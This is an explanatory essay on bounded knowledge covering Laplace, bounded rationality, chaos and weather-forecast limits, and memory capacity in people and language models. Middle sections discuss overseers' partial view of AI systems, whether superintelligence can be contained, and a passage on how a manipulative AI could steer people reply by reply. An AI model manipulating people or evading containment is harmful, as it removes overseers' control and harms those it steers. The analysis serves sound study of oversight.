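# Bounded knowledge in people and AI systems, and what it means for prediction and oversight

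## What it means to have bounded knowledge

An agent has bounded knowledge when it lacks some of the information relevant to its predictions or decisions. An agent here is anything that predicts or chooses, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Every person and every artificial intelligence (AI) system has bounded knowledge, so it is more useful to ask which information is missing, why, and how much difference having it would make. The answers affect how far ahead anyone can forecast, how people should decide when forecasts fail, and how they can supervise AI systems whose activity they only partly see.

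The standard picture of unbounded knowledge comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 English translation; original 1814), Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can analyse all these data. It could use a single formula to work out the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or the future.

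Complete information in this sense requires the laws, the full state of the world at one moment, and enough calculating power to work out its state at any other moment. Someone who knew every law and every position but could not do the calculations would still be surprised by what happened. Laplace also assumed that the present state of the world fixes the next one. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) does not address the dispute over that assumption and bases its objection on chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. The definition holds either way, because a standard can be useful even if nothing could ever meet it.

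Laplace did not think that people had complete knowledge. His best example of human prediction was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Observations roughly confirmed this date. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

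In Laplace's view, probability depends partly on what the person estimating it knows. He gives the example of three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and the other two full of white ones. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of drawing a black ball from C at one third. If they learn that A holds white balls, they should raise it to one half, and if they learn that B does too, they can be certain of drawing black, even though the urns haven't changed.

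### Five ways to lack a fact

An agent can fall short of Laplace's intelligence in at least five ways. The main reason to distinguish them is that they call for different remedies.

People can lack a fact because nobody observed it. For example, a family may come home to find the garden gate open and the dog gone, when no person or camera saw the gate open. People can also observe a fact and then forget it, as when a driver reads the number plate of the car that clipped her mirror but forgets it before she finds a pen. A camera or a notebook would have recorded these facts, but only if it had already been there.

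A fact may also follow from what someone already knows without anyone having worked it out. A drawer of grocery receipts determines what a household spent on food last year, but the household may not know the total. Formal theories of choice tend to ignore this gap by assuming logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in 1967, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

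In other cases, someone else knows the fact. The seller of a used car knows that it spent a week under flood water, but the buyer does not. She can't calculate this from what she knows, so she has to ask, and she needs some reason to trust the answer. The economist Friedrich Hayek described the same gap in knowledge across a whole economy.

The last kind is unawareness, in which the agent has never conceived of the possibility. A couple planning an outdoor wedding hire a tent against rain and a generator against power cuts, but never think that a cycle race might close the only road that morning. This is different from thinking a closure unlikely. If someone had raised it, they might have put the odds at one in fifty and still phoned the town hall. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon formally modeled part of this by separating the options open to an agent from the smaller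 set the agent "considers". He also observed that the classical theory requires the agent to specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. People can't write this gap down as a question and look for the answer, as they can with the other four.

The kinds overlap in practice. People at the town hall knew about the race all along, so the couple's gap in knowledge depended partly on whom they had talked to.

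### Bounded rationality, rational inattention and risk

The established idea closest to bounded knowledge is bounded rationality, the American social scientist Herbert Simon's proposal that real agents choose with limited information, time and computing ability. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. Two agencies ran the playgrounds jointly. They appeared to agree on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook economic method was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but the agencies could not do this because there was no measurable relation between spending and results. One administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw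 it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

Simon contrasted real people with the agent of classical theory, who knows every option, can foresee or compute the consequences of each, and can rank them all on one scale. He said that people fall short of this mainly because they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. So they search for options and satisfice, meaning they take the first one that is good enough. A house seller, for example, might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. What counts as good enough changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce.

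Simon answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by noting that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. Simon also said that simply dividing offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the last.

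Bounded knowledge concerns only the information an agent lacks, while bounded rationality also covers how the agent chooses. In chess, for example, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so neither is missing any observation, but neither can calculate the game to its end. Both ideas cover facts that nobody has worked out, such as the result of perfect play.

Rational inattention concerns information that an agent could have but chooses not to acquire, usually because of the effort required. The economist Christopher Sims started this line of work from the premise that people have a finite capacity to process information. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) gives the general model. An agent chooses how closely its actions will track the true state of the world, so as to maximise expected benefit minus a penalty for processing information. The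 penalty is usually a constant, λ, multiplied by the amount of information processed. That amount is the expected reduction in uncertainty, following Claude Shannon. A common unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one item among about a million.

One of their examples is an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality x, when turning the applicant away is worth a fixed amount R. If the employer hires a share p of applicants overall, the best policy gives

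P(hire, given x) = p·e^(x/λ) / (p·e^(x/λ) + (1 − p)·e^(R/λ)).

Suppose that p is one half. An applicant whose quality exceeds R by λ then has a 73 per cent chance of getting the job, and one whose quality exceeds it by 3λ has a 95 per cent chance. The employer makes mistakes, but fewer where they would be more serious. As attention takes less effort, the mistakes disappear. When it takes enough effort, the employer may stop reading applications and decide on prior belief alone.

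Simon himself showed that search can be modelled as a balance of costs against returns. But he pointed out that to strike this balance, the agent must estimate what further search would bring, in a situation already too complicated for it to optimise. Economists often answer that people need only behave as if they had solved the problem. That assumption may be good enough for predicting average behaviour, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to keep searching.

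Risk with known odds is the mildest case of bounded knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The gambler does not know how the bet will come out, but knows both outcomes and their chances, and can work out that it is worth €5 on average. Very few situations outside a casino are like this. Even people who have all the facts they need can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Laplace recounts that the mathematician Jean d'Alembert put the chance of at least one head in two throws of a fair coin at two thirds instead of three quarters, because he treated three cases as equally likely when they were not.

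### Language models and their overseers

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, typically a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It calculates the probabilities using a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are the model's parameters, and large models have many billions of them.

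Training sets the parameters. A training program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, compares the network's predictions with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, which helps turn a text predictor into an assistant that can answer questions, write software or operate a web browser.

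A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so it can draw only on what it stored in them during training and on the text supplied at the time, such as the user's question, a document or search results. Capacity is the amount of information that a person or a model can store, measured in bits. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits.

A language model can have all five gaps too. An event may have happened after the training text was collected. A fact may have appeared in that text once and left no usable trace in the parameters. The model may have learned two facts but miss in its answer what follows from them together. The user may know about an allergy but not mention it when asking for a recipe. The model may never generate a particular possibility, however long it runs.

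An overseer is the person or institution that sets an AI system's task and limits, follows what the system does, judges the result, and decides whether to accept it, send it back, change the system or shut it down. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to repair a fault in some software. The system reads forty files, runs two hundred commands and returns the repaired code with a short summary. The programmer reads the summary, tests the code and perhaps looks at a few of the commands. This is an example of partial observability, in which an agent or overseer sees only part of what happened. The programmer can check the remaining commands later only if they were logged. The system also lacks information, such as why the programmer wanted the repair and which other programs depend on the old behaviour.

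### Two opposite mistakes

A limit in principle need not matter in practice, though some people who take up this subject infer that it must. Calculating chess exactly is hopeless because it would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people can still play well. Simon tried two positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen further moves, eight on each side, allow something like 10^24 legal sequences, but by looking only for a clearly winning line he could cut the number he examined to fewer than 100. Two positions and a rough estimate prove little about how good the chosen moves were, but they do show that the size of a problem on paper is a poor guide to the work needed for a decent answer. Halley's comet is a stronger example. Clairaut lacked nearly everything that Laplace's intelligence would know, and hardly any of it mattered for predicting the date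 of the comet's return.

Heninger and Johnson argue that a more intelligent system would still have bounded knowledge, though others infer that it would not. They consider the most favourable case they can construct, a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics. They accept that such a system could do many tasks much better than people do. But they point out that other tasks leave little room for improvement, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because they are too hard for any intelligence to do well. They argue that some forecasts are among the tasks that are too hard.

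The urn example illustrates the same point without any physics. A person who knows only that one of the three urns holds black balls should give each urn a one-third chance of being that one, and so should a vastly more intelligent person with the same information. Greater intelligence lets an agent work out more of what follows from what it knows, and it may bring to mind possibilities that others missed. It can also help the agent learn more from the same clues or find a better place to look, so one observer may be able to infer a fact that seems out of reach to another. How much this helps has to be determined for each task. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour, the case that interests them most, are inherently unpredictable, but they describe the underlying questions about the brain as at least partly unsolved.

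## Why no predictor could know everything

Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos that the limits on prediction are low. Computer scientists have argued for limits from the theory of computation, and physicists from the fact that a predictor is part of the world it predicts. Each argument rules out Laplace's intelligence, but the arguments differ a good deal in how much they imply about forecasts people might want.

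### How small errors grow

Some of the systems people care about are chaotic, meaning that a small difference between two starting states grows exponentially. Nobody can know the starting state exactly, and because of this growth, measuring it more precisely lengthens the forecast only a little. So beyond some time, no predictor can work out what such a system will do, however much computing power it has.

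A rule from arithmetic shows how prediction can fail without any randomness. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), so each value follows exactly from the one before. But an error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average, so someone who knows that number to one part in a million can no longer predict the sequence after about twenty steps.

The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple average of the past. If a starting error ε grows at a rate λ (here a growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent), it reaches ε·e^(λt) after time t. Setting this equal to δ, the error at which the forecast stops being worth having, gives the horizon:

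T ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

If errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day), an error of 1 per cent reaches 100 per cent in about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy would extend the forecast by only 6.6 days. A forecast a year ahead would require a starting error of about one part in 10^55.

Heninger and Johnson list several sources of starting error. Instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, theories may fail in untested conditions, and outside forces disturb every system a little. Better equipment would reduce some of these errors. But heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it changes events that people can see.

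That last step requires errors to be amplified at every scale from atoms upwards, and the argument is weakest here for complicated systems. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. If amplification stops at some middle scale in the brain, atomic uncertainty may never affect what a person does. The formula can't settle whether this happens, because calculating a horizon requires first measuring how fast the errors grow.

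### The limit on weather forecasts

Researchers have measured error growth most thoroughly in weather forecasting. Heninger and Johnson claim that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place do better. The theoretical limit is usually put at two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are somewhat higher. One study estimated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days, and others put the limit at 17 days there and beyond 20 in the tropics.

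The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 for a stricter kind of limit, now often called the real butterfly effect. In ordinary chaos, forecasts can be extended indefinitely, because each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same few days. But small eddies in the atmosphere change faster than large weather systems, so smaller errors may also grow faster. If removing the errors at one scale added eight days to a forecast, at the next smaller scale four, then two, and so on, the total would never pass sixteen days, however fine the measurements became. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for calculating the real limit.

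AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of solving physical equations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting from past records would require about 10^30 years of them. Models trained on about 40 years of records now outperform the best physics-based forecasts on many common measures. The estimate was too pessimistic because it assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, while a neural network learns a general rule for how one state of the weather leads to the next.

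Even so, the horizon of a single forecast has stayed close to ten days. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation r between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions is at least 0.6. The standard 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, one of the AI models, meets this test for 9.3 days. If a forecast varies as much as real weather does, its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times that of always predicting the average, so always predicting the average is more accurate once r falls below 0.5. By that measure, Heninger and Johnson's figure is about right for a single run but too pessimistic for an average over many slightly different runs, which can keep some skill for about 23 days.

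Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states that would keep weather forecasts accurate for much longer. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times over gradually longer periods. The average adjustment was no larger than the usual error in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33.

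None of these runs was an ordinary forecast, because every adjustment used the weather that the run was supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting states in real time. A run can also match past weather for the wrong reason. Someone who has watched a pinball's path can adjust the launch angle in a slightly faulty simulation until the simulated ball follows the same path, but the angle may be wrong in a way that cancels out the simulation's error.

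Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving their starting states to Pangu-Weather. At day four, where the benefit was greatest, the error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather takes in less of the starting information than GraphCast, which may explain part of the difference. But a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), points to the pinball problem too. When Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, the forecasts improved by a similar amount. When they adjusted both, many combinations worked about equally well. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, and the gap between the two models' average gains shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, so some of the original gain had probably come from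 cancelling GraphCast's own faults.

GraphCast may also be easier to fit than the atmosphere is to predict. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect, and attributed this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this by training twelve networks of identical design on records of varying completeness from a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times better than the networks that saw everything. Their errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the system itself. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off between realistic error growth and forecast skill. Error growth in its 1-hour version is closer to the butterfly effect than in its 24-hour version, but the 1-hour version stays useful for only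 2.0 days.

The same missing detail lets AI models run the weather backwards, which physical simulations cannot do for long. Friction and mixing wipe out differences, and reversing them in a simulation makes small errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to step backwards through the weather records, and it stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that stepped forwards.

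Slow error growth in an AI model is weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim, however, compared GraphCast with the real weather, not with another run of GraphCast, and they think a month-long match is easiest to explain if large-scale weather is predictable that far ahead. They may be right, and nobody has proved that two weeks is the limit. But to make the case for a month, researchers would need forecasts from starting states chosen without knowing the outcome.

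### Questions that no program can settle

Even with perfect measurements, a predictor would still have to do the calculations, and some questions have no general method of calculation. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program answers the question only if the program stops. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can answer it in every case. If a checking program could, a programmer could write a second program that gives the checker its own code and stops only if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong about that program whatever it predicted, so no such checker can exist.

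Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it will ever print a zero. Rice's theorem applies only to what a program does, so it doesn't rule out checking features of the program's text, such as the number of lines, which is easy to count.

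In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to harm. They imagine a program that runs another program, T, in isolation and then does something harmful. It does harm only if T stops, so a checker that could always recognise harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Checking such a machine would mean checking every possible program, so they conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment.

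The main objection came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to check. Researchers have used formal verification, the mathematical proof of facts about software, to show that an operating system correctly implements its design. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI system so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

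Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as train-scheduling software, and argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not stay within those restrictions. They have a point, because an AI system that writes and runs its own software runs programs its designers never saw. But they set a very high standard for containment, requiring the guard to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act at all other times. The theorem does not rule out a guard that stops every doubtful case, which would prevent harm but also block many harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues also acknowledge that an approximate check could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. The disagreement is about how much useful work a checkable system could do, a question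 that computability theory cannot answer.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe what a checkable system might look like. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of steps and so always stops. A second program can then check each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless default. A network that runs in a loop and controls when the loop ends is not guaranteed to stop, but adding a counter that forces it to stop restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a program that recognises unacceptable outputs, and they acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty.

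A mathematical game called the busy beaver gives some idea of how the general limit affects particular cases. It uses Turing machines, simplified computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a small table of rules. The number of states in a machine is the number of rows in its table. The aim is to find the machine with a given number of states that runs longest on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can do this for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state case was still open, with about 40 machines unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled it by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run is 47,176,870 steps, a result confirmed with a proof-checking program. It was the first new value in over 40 years. Six states may be far harder, since one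 six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

Real computers have finite memory, which in principle removes the halting problem. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it must repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore run the machine until it halts or repeats a state. With one million bits, a tiny memory by modern standards, this could take about 10^301,030 steps.

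### Predictors made of matter

No physical computer could finish that check. A computer's energy limits its speed to about 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, under the usual assumptions. The physicist Seth Lloyd considered the extreme case of a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole. It could perform about 10^32 operations on 10^16 bits in the 10^-19 seconds before it evaporated. If all the matter in the universe formed one such computer, it would perform roughly 10^229 operations in its lifetime.

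Physics also limits how much information a given volume of space can hold, and a predictor occupies only part of the universe. Suppose its memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m. The memory can be in 2^n states, but the world as a whole can be in 2^(n+m), so each memory state is compatible with 2^m states of the world. Unless natural laws rule out nearly all of those states, the predictor can't hold a complete description of the world that contains it.

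These limits rule out exhaustive search and complete description, but they have little to do with ordinary forecasts. Many of the bounds are loose, and some have exceptions. For example, erasing a bit must release a little heat, but a computer that never erases anything avoids that limit. Very few known physical limits directly obstruct current technology. A forecaster also doesn't need a full description of the world, as Clairaut's work on Halley's comet showed.

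In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert derived a different kind of limit, which doesn't depend on a predictor's size or speed. He treats observing, predicting and remembering as versions of one task, in which a physical device reaches a conclusion about the universe that contains it. Consider a predictor that answers questions by turning a lamp on for yes and leaving it off for no. Someone asks whether the lamp will be off at noon, when the answer is due. The predictor will be wrong whether it answers yes, which turns the lamp on, or no, which leaves it off. Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), adds that a device may also fail to reach any conclusion, just as a program may fail to stop.

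Wolpert also defines a "strong" inference device, roughly one that can work out what other devices would conclude, and proves that no universe can contain more than one. The reason is similar. If two devices could each predict the other completely, one could use its prediction to do the opposite of what the other predicted.

The obvious weakness of this argument is that the impossible questions are rather special. The lamp question is impossible because giving an answer always makes that answer false. The date of a comet's return doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. Even where people react to a forecast, a correct one may exist. Suppose drivers would wait 40 minutes for a ferry if nobody published a forecast, and each extra 3 minutes of forecast wait keeps enough of them away to cut the real wait by 1 minute. A forecast of 30 minutes then cuts the wait by 10 minutes, to exactly 30. Wolpert's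 result shows that every predictor has questions it can't answer, but not that those questions are common or important.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) tries to connect chaos with the limits of formal reasoning. It starts from the horizon formula and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Ganguly proposes that an agent therefore cannot compute its own prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The preprint only sketches a proof and claims no new incompleteness results or new bounds on chaotic systems.

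Ganguly's sketch adds little because it depends on the word "arbitrary", as the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues does, and a forecaster usually faces one particular environment. The sketch also asserts a link to the halting problem without constructing it, and its two halves are hard to reconcile. If errors grow at least as fast as the formula assumes, they must pass the tolerated level by a definite time. A reasoner that knows the growth rate would only have to check up to that time, and a search with a fixed end is not a halting problem. In practice, a forecaster can estimate a horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened, as meteorologists do. Ganguly also suggests that similar limits may explain why errors build up when language models reason at length, but he describes the idea as illustrative, not empirical.

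### Forecasting averages and steering

A predictor that can't track individual events may still be able to predict their statistics. If the starting number is known only roughly, nobody can predict where the sequence produced by repeatedly applying 4x(1 − x) will be after a thousand steps. But for almost every starting number between 0 and 1, the sequence spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems and generate typical examples of how these systems behave.

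They describe two exceptions. In some systems the statistics drift unpredictably, and in others the long-run pattern depends on how the system started. Even these systems may keep some patterns, such as how a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed. In climate research, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on simplified output from detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce key statistics of those simulations. But they also cite simpler models that lacked some of the variables and could not reproduce how a system responds when outside conditions change.

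An agent can also steer a system that it can't forecast far ahead. In the earlier example, errors double every two days, and a 1 per cent error ruins the forecast within a fortnight. If the agent takes a fresh measurement every six hours, a 1 per cent error grows only to about 1.09 per cent before the next one. If the agent can also push the system back towards its target each time, much as a cyclist does to stay upright, it may keep the system there indefinitely without knowing where it would have gone on its own. This works only if the agent can observe often enough and push hard enough, which it can't do with the weather. Wolpert also extends his impossibility results to control, so no device inside the universe could control everything in it.

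The possibility of steering weakens Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that, if human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people and gain precise, long-term control over them. A manipulator who sees each reply before choosing the next message needs to predict only one reply at a time. How much unpredictability protects people would then depend on how often the manipulator can observe them and how strongly it can influence them.

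## How much a person or a language model can store

Physical limits are too loose to show how much a particular person or model can remember, so researchers have tested people and models on material whose information content they can calculate. Their results put what a person learns in a lifetime somewhere between about a hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters can hold a few gigabytes. (A gigabyte is 8 billion bits.)

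### Human memory

The best-known estimate comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, whose *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) used several methods and arrived at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains one of them. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory would raise the score. Landauer could often subtract the points anyone could get by guessing, by comparing people who had seen the material with people who had not. He then converted what people had retained into bits and divided it by the time they spent studying.

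People took in close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Someone who kept this up for 16 hours a day over 70 years would take in about 3 billion bits, before any forgetting.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe another of Landauer's methods. He imagined that the brain assigns each picture a random code. A person mistakes a new picture for an old one when the two share a code, so he could estimate the length of the codes from the error rate. For example, someone who has seen 2,500 pictures would make this mistake about 14 per cent of the time with 14-bit codes, but over 90 per cent of the time with 10-bit codes. Landauer's estimates fell between 10 and 14 bits per picture, and a later large experiment gave 13.8.

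Merkle thinks the billion-bit total is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The total leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and it depends on people learning in daily life at about the rate they do in a laboratory. Landauer (1988) replied to a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Someone who remembers a billion bits may have the capacity to store many more.

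Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English comes to about 12.5 million bits, or 1 per cent of Landauer's total. Nearly all of it is word meanings, which they calculate as 40,000 words at 300 bits each. Grammar takes less than 1,000 bits.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people take in information and act on it, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not, because the text comes out the same (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

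Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving, since finger speed alone might limit typists. A record holder at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded took about 5.5 seconds to memorise the scrambled cube beforehand. The cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50, so the figure of 10 bits a second is a rough order of magnitude.

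Someone who learned 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in just under 4 gigabytes. This figure is about 30 times Landauer's estimate and is deliberately generous, since nobody learns without sleeping or remembers everything. At the card champion's rate, the total would be about 7 gigabytes.

Both estimates may miss what people learn without being aware of it. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister answer a similar objection with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. But if the kittens went from expecting edges across a 180-degree range of angles to expecting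 them across only 40 degrees, they had learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

The calculation shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information. It is less convincing as a general answer because learning to balance or to recognise hundreds of faces may involve many separate details rather than a single range of angles.

Counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells, gives a much higher figure. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each to get around 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of connections would not make a working brain. The estimate also assumes that synapses hold memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, doubts this, partly because the brain replaces most of the tiny spines that mark synapses in the hippocampus every two weeks, while memories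 can last a lifetime. Cook suggests instead that gene activity inside the cell stores memories, and acknowledges that this is speculative. If he is right, counting synapses does not measure memory capacity, but the estimates from behaviour would stand because they do not depend on where the brain keeps its memories.

### Facts that a model can use

A language model's capacity is hard to measure with real facts, because nobody knows how many bits of fact its training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, solved this by inventing people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. It chose the birth date from 67,200 possibilities, the university from 300, and so on. These choices come to about 47 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The program then wrote these facts up as short English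 biographies, varying the wording and sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained new models on only these biographies and measured how well each one predicted the facts. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300 has learned nothing about it, while one that gives it a probability close to 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. They added up these amounts to find the minimum information the model must hold, then divided by the number of parameters to get its capacity per parameter. They repeated this with models of many sizes and up to 20 million invented people. After enough training, the models consistently stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width.

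"Enough" meant that each fact came up about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold. Marking the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, cut the 20-fold loss to about twofold.

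Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, which they put at 20.5 billion words. This is true only if the text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Their sample biography contains nearly 0.9 bits per word, so the claim depends on how repetitive real text is.

### Random strings

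A model that correctly completes a sum may have memorised that line of text, or it may have learned to add. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) call the second possibility generalisation. They ruled it out by training models on random strings, in which each symbol was independent of the others and all symbols were equally likely. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them.

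The information in a random string is also known exactly. A string of 100 symbols, each picked at random from 1,024, holds 1,000 bits. If a trained model's predictions would let someone write the same string in 300 bits, the model holds the other 700. Morris and colleagues added up the bits the model held across a dataset, and used ever larger datasets until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

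This figure and the earlier figure of 2 can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that a model had to pick out of varied English sentences and could later recall when asked. Morris and colleagues counted anything that helped a model reproduce an exact sequence, and their models had no sentences to interpret. So 3.6 bits is closer to a model's raw storage, and 2 bits is closer to the factual knowledge it can use.

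A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. This is 16 to 29 times Landauer's estimate for a person, though he measured what people had retained, not how much they could hold.

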